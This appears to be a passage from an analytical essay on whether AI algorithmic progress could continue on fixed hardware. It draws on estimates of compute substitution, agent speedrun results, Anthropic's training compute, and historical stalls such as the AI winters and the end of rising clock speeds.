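Davidson (2026) acknowledges in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale-dependent algorithms can inflate estimates of r and so weaken the case for runaway progress on fixed hardware. For example, a method might save 10% of the compute in a small run but give a fourfold gain in a run 1,000 times larger. A researcher who waits until runs have grown that much would credit the method with the whole fourfold gain, most of which would not have appeared on fixed hardware.

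Davidson thinks the error is small in practice because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months or every year, when compute has grown only a little. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a roughly threefold efficiency gain.

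To find the gain at constant compute, the company should instead train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold instead of threefold.

Even this small correction could matter because the estimates of r are so close to 1. Since r is proportional to the growth of efficiency on a log scale, it would fall by about 17% (log 2.5 / log 3 = 0.83). Davidson and Houlden's central estimate would drop from 1.2 to 1.0, the threshold between a loop that speeds up and one that slows down.

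The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which gives an idea of how large the correction could be. If each year's new methods depended on scale as strongly, tripling compute would make their advantage about 1.5 times larger (3^0.39). A measured threefold gain would then be twofold at constant compute, and an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.7. Most methods since 2017 seem to depend on scale much less, so the true correction is probably smaller.

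Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison, because only they can test their newest methods at last year's scale. Even that comparison would not show how quickly the companies would run out of ideas if the scale never changed.

### Whether discovery takes large experiments

A method that works well at scale may still take little compute to find. The transformer is the best example. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in the original paper, which ran on one machine with eight GPUs, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in a little over a day.

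Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more pessimistic about small experiments. They reviewed well-known inventions and found that the largest gains came from methods that work best with a lot of compute. They estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold from the transformer and 7- to 11-fold from sparse models, compared with less than twofold from methods that help at any scale.

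They then tested several methods on language models of two sizes. Each figure in the table is the compute an unmodified model needed divided by the compute needed with the new method, so a figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | About 50 million weights | About 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
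| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that some methods look harmful in small models but improve with scale. A researcher with little compute might have rejected these methods.

Critics have replied that developers adopted multi-query attention to reduce the memory a finished model needs as it writes, not to make training more efficient, and the experiments did not measure that memory. An engineer can also predict the saving from the design, without a large training run. Sparse attention is mainly for very long texts. Neither method beat the unmodified model, even at the larger size, so the tests do not show that either becomes valuable at scale.

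Sanderson and colleagues call the methods in the first three rows independent of compute, but together they were only about half as useful in the larger model as in the smaller one. Two nearby sizes are too few to tell whether that decline would continue. If it did, methods that researchers found in small models would contribute less to leading ones.

Discovering better algorithms depends on whether researchers can predict the results of a large run from small ones, and they often can. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from runs with about a thousandth of its compute. If a method's advantage grows along a smooth curve, a researcher can measure it at several small sizes and extend the curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer. This extrapolation fails when a method has no effect below a certain size. A researcher on the Chicago experiments also points out that a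 "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100 GPUs.

### What a cap on compute would have prevented

Barnett tested the same question on a larger set of 36 inventions used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half of the inventions would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100 chips per project. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them sometimes took many chips.

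This is good evidence that useful ideas do not always need huge experiments. But Barnett counts every invention equally, and the papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. The list also excludes reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, so some of the half that exceeded the cap might have been possible too.

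The compute used to develop new methods is also rising. Among projects that needed a significant amount, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware's computing capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued, a typical project in 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Such projects would still be feasible if hardware stalled. The largest known data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough to run 1,500 of them at once. If each project's computing needs kept doubling about every 11 months, the number the site could run at once would halve at the same rate, and after about ten years a single project would fill it. A stall would therefore limit how many ideas a company could test long before it limited the size of a single test.

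### How far labor can replace experiments

AI researchers could partly make up for having fewer experiments by choosing better ones, stopping bad ones early and learning more from each result. Economists describe this kind of replacement with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

research speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labor and K is experimental compute, both relative to their present levels. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes the kind Tadepalli used, in which more labor always speeds up research, but by less and less. If ρ is negative, research needs both inputs, and adding labor alone eventually stops helping.

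The ceiling is easy to find. With compute frozen, K stays at 1. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves:

maximum speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

These ceilings limit the speed of research, not how good software can get. Progress would first jump and then slow down as improvements became harder to find. Suppose efficiency now doubles in six months and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. Taking agents from a 16-hour time horizon to one working month would require 7.5 doublings of efficiency. With unlimited labor from the start, those doublings would take about three years if ρ is −0.2, 16 years if it is −0.4, and 45 years if it is −1. If the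 difficulty rose half as fast on a log scale (β = 0.5), those times would fall to about six months, 2.7 years and 7.5 years.

The usual economic evidence is consistent with almost any of these outcomes. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviews earlier estimates of how well machines and workers replace each other. Their range corresponds to a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, or a ceiling between 1.8-fold and 100-fold. But AI laboratories differ from factories, and none of those estimates covers workers who can think faster than people or copy themselves.

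Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor and compute can replace each other. When they measured total research compute, the two replaced each other easily (ρ of about 0.6), so a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on progress. But labor and compute hardly replaced each other when they instead measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of a leading model.

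The two estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a leading-scale experiment rose. Companies responded to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per researcher, which suggests that they can substitute one for the other. But leading models grew faster than chips got cheaper, and companies kept paying for large experiments, as they would if they needed them. The right estimate therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments at the scale of the best models. The transformer's history and Barnett's list suggest that they often do not, so the second estimate is probably too pessimistic. Both estimates are imprecise, though, because they cover only four companies.

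Davidson argued in 2025 that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because researchers can run smaller experiments when compute is scarce. The table shows why recent progress has not settled this. With ten times the labor, research is 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast for any ρ between −0.4 and 0, a difference far smaller than the errors in measuring AI's effect on research. The estimates of ρ imply clearly different speeds only with hundreds or thousands of times the labor, and by then a company would need to know whether the estimate it was relying on was right.

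### What agents spend on small experiments

METR tried to measure how cost-effectively agents improve methods. Its test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. By March 2026 the record was under 90 seconds. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

METR then compared this with what agents achieved for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it improves the code as much as people would. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. In six long runs, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest ones before their progress leveled off.

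Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If the AI's own work were free, a company could do only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much research of the same kind for the same money. But the agents had constant access to four machines full of H100s, and METR thinks they used them wastefully. Experiments could take a smaller share at a company that was short of compute and made its agents use it more carefully.

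The contest also gives some of the best evidence that small experiments can help improve larger models. Contestants invented the optimizer Muon for the contest, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. By some measures, the compute-efficiency of training a model of this size has improved 700-fold since GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year, without any increase in scale. That is far more than Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments would suggest. Part of this gain comes from tuning everything to one model and one target, so not all of it would carry over to others.

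Agents have since improved. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest that tests only optimizers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in just under nine days, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. This shows rapid progress in finding better methods with a fixed, very small amount of compute, but people had already shown how much improvement was possible in this contest.

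### Modest training runs and huge research budgets

The strongest recent evidence that better algorithms don't depend on growing computing power comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may still have used more.

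Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, although the long-run trend would have implied more than 100 times as much. Larger training runs can explain only a small part of the difference between these models and GPT-4.

This does not show that Anthropic could have done it on fixed hardware. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours on H100s at 40% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest went on serving customers, but enough remained for a very large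 number of experiments.

Anthropic's record is therefore good evidence that new methods can bring gains without much larger training runs, but it offers almost no evidence about whether researchers could have found those methods without more compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Other companies may also depend more on scale. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. But the company's spending suggests it is not counting on that happening without more chips.

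### Why old abilities get cheaper so fast

The cost of getting a given score on a benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

Better hardware can explain only a small part of this fall in price. If computing power per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, better software and thinner profit margins account for the remaining fall of nearly ninefold a year. Agents at any given level of capability would therefore keep getting much cheaper to run for some time after chips stopped improving.

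Reproducing an existing ability with less compute is easier than creating a new one. Once a large model can do something, developers can train a small model on its answers, so the small model's efficiency depends partly on an earlier training run that used far more compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models they start from. A reader of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its estimate relied on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

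If companies could no longer afford larger training runs, this source of savings would shrink as small models caught up with the largest existing ones, and further savings would have to come from new methods. In the meantime, if costs fell ninefold each year, a fixed stock of chips could run about 80 times as many agents of the same ability after two years.

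## Past stalls in AI and computing and what ended them

AI has recovered from every stall so far, but often by abandoning the method that had stalled. Rule-based translation and expert systems never regained their former prominence, and single processors never again improved as fast as they once had. Neural networks did recover, but it took four decades.

These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem about what would happen if hardware gains ended, because chips kept improving during nearly all of them. Neural networks could not have recovered without those better chips.

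### Machine translation after 1966

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. The project's leader thought machines might be able to translate texts in whole technical fields within three to five years. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation research, then set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results.

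ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw no prospect of a useful system soon and found no shortage of human translators. American funding for machine translation then nearly disappeared for about a decade.

The underlying problem was the method, which faster computers would not have fixed. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had illustrated this with the sentence "The box was in the pen." To translate "pen" correctly, a program needs the information that a toy box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen, and grammar rules don't supply it.

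Useful translation systems first appeared in narrow fields. From the late 1970s, a Canadian system called Météo translated weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and few ambiguous words. General translation needed a different approach, and around 1990 IBM researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistical estimates of the most likely translation, based on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006. Its switch to neural networks in 2016 cut errors by about 60% on average in Google's own tests.

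Funding returned after about ten years, but a general system that ordinary people found useful took about 40. Methods that learn from data replaced the rule-based method that ALPAC criticized.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. His main objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a plan has d steps with b options at each, a program that tries every plan has to examine b^d of them. With ten options and 20 steps, that is 10^20 plans. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time, so Lighthill expected programs that solved toy problems to fail on real ones.

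The council cut its support, and AI research carried on at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million. The government launched it largely because Japan had announced a plan to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers.

The slump in British funding lasted about ten years, and foreign competition ended it before anyone had answered Lighthill's objection. Machine learning later provided a good answer, because it can teach a program which options are worth examining. Search recovered as a method only when combined with learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 by using neural networks to pick out promising moves.

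### Expert systems and Lisp machines after 1987

An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers collected from human specialists. The best-known commercial example, XCON, chose the components for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold and reportedly saved the company about $25 million a year. Many companies built their own systems on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language at the time.

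The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that they could run Lisp well enough for much less money. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of ordinary processors grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, until the early 2000s. At that rate, a specialized machine that starts out three times as fast loses its lead in less than three years (log 3 / log 1.5 = 2.7).

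Expert systems gave poor answers in cases their rules did not cover, and every new product or procedure required more rules, which could conflict with the old ones. Japan's fifth-generation project, which built computers for a similar style of logical reasoning, ended in 1992 without producing a commercial successor.

Interest in AI recovered gradually during the 1990s as researchers turned to programs that learn from data, in areas such as speech recognition and fraud detection. Companies still use if-then rules in ordinary business software, but expert systems never again led the field.

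### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed its limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, a perceptron outputs 1 when:

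w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

To output 0 when both inputs are 0, the perceptron needs a threshold θ of at least 0. To output 1 when only one input is 1, it needs the weights w₁ and w₂ to each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so it wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. More training or computing power can't fix this, because no values of w₁, w₂ and θ produce all the correct outputs.

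In 1969, *Perceptrons* showed that a network with one layer of weights cannot compute some simple functions, such as XOR. A second layer makes this possible, but researchers had no widely known way to train one. Many of them moved to other methods, and so did the funding. Backpropagation, which several people had discovered independently, became well known in 1986 and gave researchers a way to train these networks.

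Neural networks still had too little computing power and data to beat the alternatives on most tasks, and they fell out of favor again in the 1990s. The decisive result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on 1.2 million labeled images. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. In the main image-recognition contest, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

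Figures for later models in *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) imply that AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1986, could do at most about 1.9 billion operations per second, so a single training run would have taken more than eight years. Researchers would also have needed many trial runs.

If chips had stopped improving in 1986, neural networks might still look like a minor technique. This counts against the view that software alone can sustain progress. Some method that researchers already know today could also look minor only because it needs better hardware.

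### The end of rising clock speeds

Until the early 2000s, programmers could speed up their programs by waiting for a faster processor. Performance rose 50% a year, or more than 650-fold in 16 years. Chip designers raised the clock speed (the number of ticks per second) and got more instructions done in each tick. But they raised clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed, and chips grew hotter. According to the National Research Council, air cooling can handle only about 130 watts per chip.

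Growth in processor clock speeds has been stalled for over 20 years. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and canceled its planned 4-gigahertz version, though it had once expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at just over 6 gigahertz, an increase of about 2.5% a year. Single-processor performance grew only about 3.5% a year after 2015, according to John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture.

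Chip makers responded by putting several processors on each chip. This helps only with work that a program can split up. If 90% of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the gain is:

speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / n)

Sixteen processors make such a program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast.

Neural networks largely escaped this limit because most of their work is matrix multiplication, which is easy to split into parts that run in parallel. Lohn and Musser describe the parallel computing behind AI's growth as largely a by-product of fears that chips would stagnate. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that chips with several processors would soon reach power limits too, and recommended chips designed for particular applications. AI accelerators, including Google's TPUs, fit that description. The old limit still partly constrains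 agents, since each step depends on the result of the one before.

The price of computing has also stalled before. Lohn and Musser found that the price of an ordinary 32-bit operation had not fallen since 2017. At cloud prices, Nvidia's A100 from 2020 offered only 5% more of these operations per dollar than the V100 from 2017. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 during this period. Developers spent more, and newer chips trained networks two to three times as fast by using less precise numbers. Developers could not gain nearly as much from lower precision in a future stall.

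### Computers that never took over

While silicon was improving quickly, several expensive attempts to replace it failed. IBM spent well over a decade on a computer made of Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that can flip in about ten trillionths of a second. It ended the program in 1983. The fast memory chips had proved hard to make, and silicon chips would have closed much of the gap during a further delay.

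Gallium arsenide looked more practical because it works at room temperature and electrons move through it about six times as easily as through silicon. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used it for the Cray-3. Cray's company installed just one, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide wafers were fragile and expensive, and engineers could not easily build the low-power paired transistors that make CMOS efficient. Manufacturers still use the material in other products, such as lasers and the radio amplifiers in mobile phones.

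CMOS was also once a new technology, and it was slower than the circuits it replaced. The National Research Council recounts that most processor designers switched to it by the mid-1980s because the two kinds of circuit they had been using were running too hot. CMOS used less than a tenth of the energy per operation, and it kept improving as transistors shrank. The older circuits were also made of silicon, so chip makers could keep much of what they had learned.

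A new platform's chances therefore depend as much on how fast existing chips are improving as on how good the platform is. Against processors improving at 3.5% a year, a threefold lead lasts about 32 years, which helps explain why specialized chips did so well after 2005. But the price-performance of AI chips now rises 49% a year, so a new platform would again lose a threefold lead in under three years. A real stall in CMOS would improve the odds for today's candidate platforms, as Kurzweil's argument implies, but it would not make any of them work.

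### Do technologies follow S-curves?

Kurzweil's argument is a version of a common idea about technology. Progress with any one technology is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears its limits, tracing an S on a graph. A successor then starts its own S-curve. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularized this idea in 1986 and advised companies to switch to the successor before the old curve flattened.

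In a 1992 study of disk drives, Clayton Christensen found that companies using the same technology reached a plateau at different times. IBM moved early to a new kind of recording head, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept getting large gains from the old kind. A plateau at one company can therefore mean that the company stopped trying to improve the technology.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) tracked 14 technologies in four markets, including printers and computer monitors. The performance of most stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, sometimes more than once, instead of following a single S-curve. Some rival technologies overtook each other repeatedly, while others never did. These were consumer and office products, so the results may not carry over to AI, but they are a reason not to treat the first flat stretch as the end of progress.

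Even when a technology does follow an S-curve, its ceiling is hard to see in advance. The usual formula is:

Y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Y is performance, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, t is time and m is the midpoint. Early on, this curve is almost identical to exponential growth. When performance reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential curve. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ranged from about 3 to 12 hours, so a 10% shortfall would be too small to detect. Agents' time horizon could therefore be little more than three doublings from a ceiling without the trend clearly showing it.

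### The 2024 reports about pretraining

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Larger pretraining runs were apparently bringing smaller gains than the companies had hoped. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor describe how quickly the industry went from believing in larger models to declaring that approach dead. They thought the verdict was premature because very little new information had come out.

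The method that filled the gap was already in use in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released two months before the reports. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a major innovation in training rather than a lot more training compute.

The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model.

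| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | No | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147 |

The larger model scored about 7 points higher than GPT-4o, but o1 had already gained 12. Each score is uncertain by several points. AI progress never paused on this index, and it nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024.

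Pretraining itself took longer to recover. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the company's pretraining loss for models since GPT-3.5. The loss is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI calculated it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose about 2% a year and then about 17% a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out nearly three years later. Nearly all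 of OpenAI's progress in between must then have come from training after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models.

A shortage of chips probably didn't cause the stall, since the compute available to developers grew rapidly throughout. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once, with far more compute available. If so, the apparent limit was largely due to engineering problems at one company.

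The data are inconclusive. OpenAI's test set is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the comparison. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that the same figures confirm that pretraining never stalled and just got less attention than reinforcement learning. At a minimum, the 2024 reports were poor evidence of a ceiling.

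### CSET's 2022 forecast

People who predict a plateau in AI can be right that an input will stop growing so fast but wrong that progress will stall. For example, Lohn and Musser argued in a January 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had measured for the largest models between 2012 and 2018.

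Lohn and Musser calculated that, if the trend continued, the largest model would cost $450 million to train at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the annual output of the US economy. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US output by May 2027. They also calculated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. The trend therefore had to break within two to three years, if it had not done so already.

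The trend did break, since doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, and training compute has grown only about fivefold a year since 2020. Had the trend continued, the largest model of mid-2025 would have used nearly a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. But the slowdown had begun before the forecast. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years.

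Lohn and Musser estimated that training GPT-4 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP if it was a hundred times the size of GPT-3. That is only about twice Epoch AI's later estimate of the compute used to train it. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* was less accurate when it later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing.

The paper's prediction about AI itself is harder to judge. It predicted that progress would continue and come increasingly from better algorithms, but questioned whether algorithms and hardware could fully make up for slower growth in compute. By its figures, algorithms became 25 times as efficient at image recognition from 2012 to 2018 while the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, so algorithms supplied about 20% of the combined growth on a log scale. Recent estimates of sixfold growth from algorithms and fivefold growth from compute put the algorithms' share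 at just over half.

So the shift happened, and went further than the paper suggested. Capabilities also grew faster after 2024, while compute grew more slowly than before. But Epoch AI's index covers hardly any models from before 2022, so nobody can use it to check whether progress is faster now than in the 2010s.

### Epoch AI's 2025 forecast

Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, argued that progress in reasoning models might slow once their training compute could no longer grow so quickly. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. If that growth continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Its compute could then grow only about fourfold a year.

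The best public figure for the compute used in reasoning training was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP. A tenfold increase every three to five months would close that gap in about 7 to 11 months.

You's forecast of a slowdown came with several conditions. Progress could slow sooner if companies ran out of suitable problems to train on. But if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains, progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed. Some coverage dropped these conditions. For example, Requiroso (2025) presented the possible slowdown as a definite prediction in the headline *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*.

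No such slowdown had appeared 18 months later. Epoch AI's own index was still rising linearly at 14 points a year in November 2026, and agents' time horizons were doubling faster than before. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, which forecast much better results as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, was more accurate about that period.

It is less clear whether You's forecast about reasoning training was wrong, because developers do not publish how much compute they use for it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might have come from large-scale reinforcement learning that it adopted later, in which case the method was still producing big gains well after the forecast. But if METR is right that AI's help with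 research caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, reasoning training could have slowed roughly when You predicted.

### What six cases can show

The table compares the six stalls. Most of the dates are approximate, since neither funding nor progress stopped or restarted in a single year.

| What stalled | Main cause | How long | What ended it | Did the same method recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in the US | Method, then money | 10 years for funding, 40 for a useful general system | Learning from translated text | No |
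| British AI | Method, then money | 10 years | Public funding in response to Japan | Partly, once search used learning |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Method, and cheaper ordinary computers | 5–10 years | Programs that learn from data | No |
| Neural networks | Method until 1986, then hardware and data | 43 years, with a partial revival in between | Backpropagation, GPUs and large datasets | Yes |
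| Single-processor speed | Hardware | Over 20 years so far | Parallel chips, for AI and similar work | No |
| Pretraining at OpenAI | Probably method or engineering | About 3 years | Reasoning models first, then better pretraining | Yes |

AI as a whole got past all six stalls, but six is a small sample. If each stall had a 39% chance of being permanent, AI would still get past all six about one time in 20 (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The stalls were also not independent, since the same growth in computing power helped end several of them.

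The choice of cases also makes recovery look more likely than it is. Historians write about AI winters partly because AI later succeeded, and they tend to leave out technologies that stalled for good, like the Josephson computer. A recovery can also come too late to matter for a forecast. Someone who predicted in 1969 that neural networks would succeed was right, but had to wait until 2012 to see it happen.

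None of the six stalls shows what happens when hardware gains stop altogether. Even after clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers kept fitting more transistors on each chip, and AI could use them. The record is therefore good evidence that researchers will get around a failed method, but much weaker evidence that they would do so quickly on chips that no longer improve.

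## What evidence would tell a temporary pause from a lasting ceiling

If agents stopped improving, the best way to find out why would be to check whether extra compute still made them better. If it did, the stall would be a pause, and if it didn't, the current methods would have reached a ceiling. A chart of progress over time wouldn't show which had happened, and most of the data that would is private.

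Neither had happened by late 2026, when agents were still improving quickly on the main measures.

### Why a chart over time cannot settle it

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exponential. If Y is performance on the S-curve and K is its ceiling, the gap is:

shortfall below the exponential = Y / K

When performance reaches half its ceiling, it is half what the exponential trend would predict. METR's time horizons have usually had errors of about a factor of two in each direction, so a single estimate would not reveal the slowdown until agents were halfway to the ceiling.

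The table shows a time horizon that starts out doubling every 3.6 months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall | Doubling time at that point | Months since a tenth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4 months | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 4.8 months | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months | 11 |
| 75% | 75% | 14 months | 17 |
| 90% | 90% | 36 months | 23 |

Agents would still be improving at about their long-run pace of one doubling every seven months when they were halfway to the ceiling. Many people would mistake that for a return to normal after an unusually fast period.

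Researchers can spot a bend earlier by combining results from many models, because random errors partly cancel out, but errors that affect every model remain. A lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR has misjudged how long those tasks take people, the trend will be wrong at its upper end, where a bend would appear.

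Short trends can also make progress look too fast. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that a time horizon doubling every month would reach 11,136 hours by the end of the year, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay called this unlikely, and in November the best agents had a time horizon of about a working week. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the company's older trend, according to figures a reader quoted in a comment on the essay.

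More than one explanation can fit the same scores. METR analysed Anthropic's models and ruled out a single jump with no change of pace afterwards. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. The two explanations give different forecasts because a jump happens only once, while a faster pace continues.

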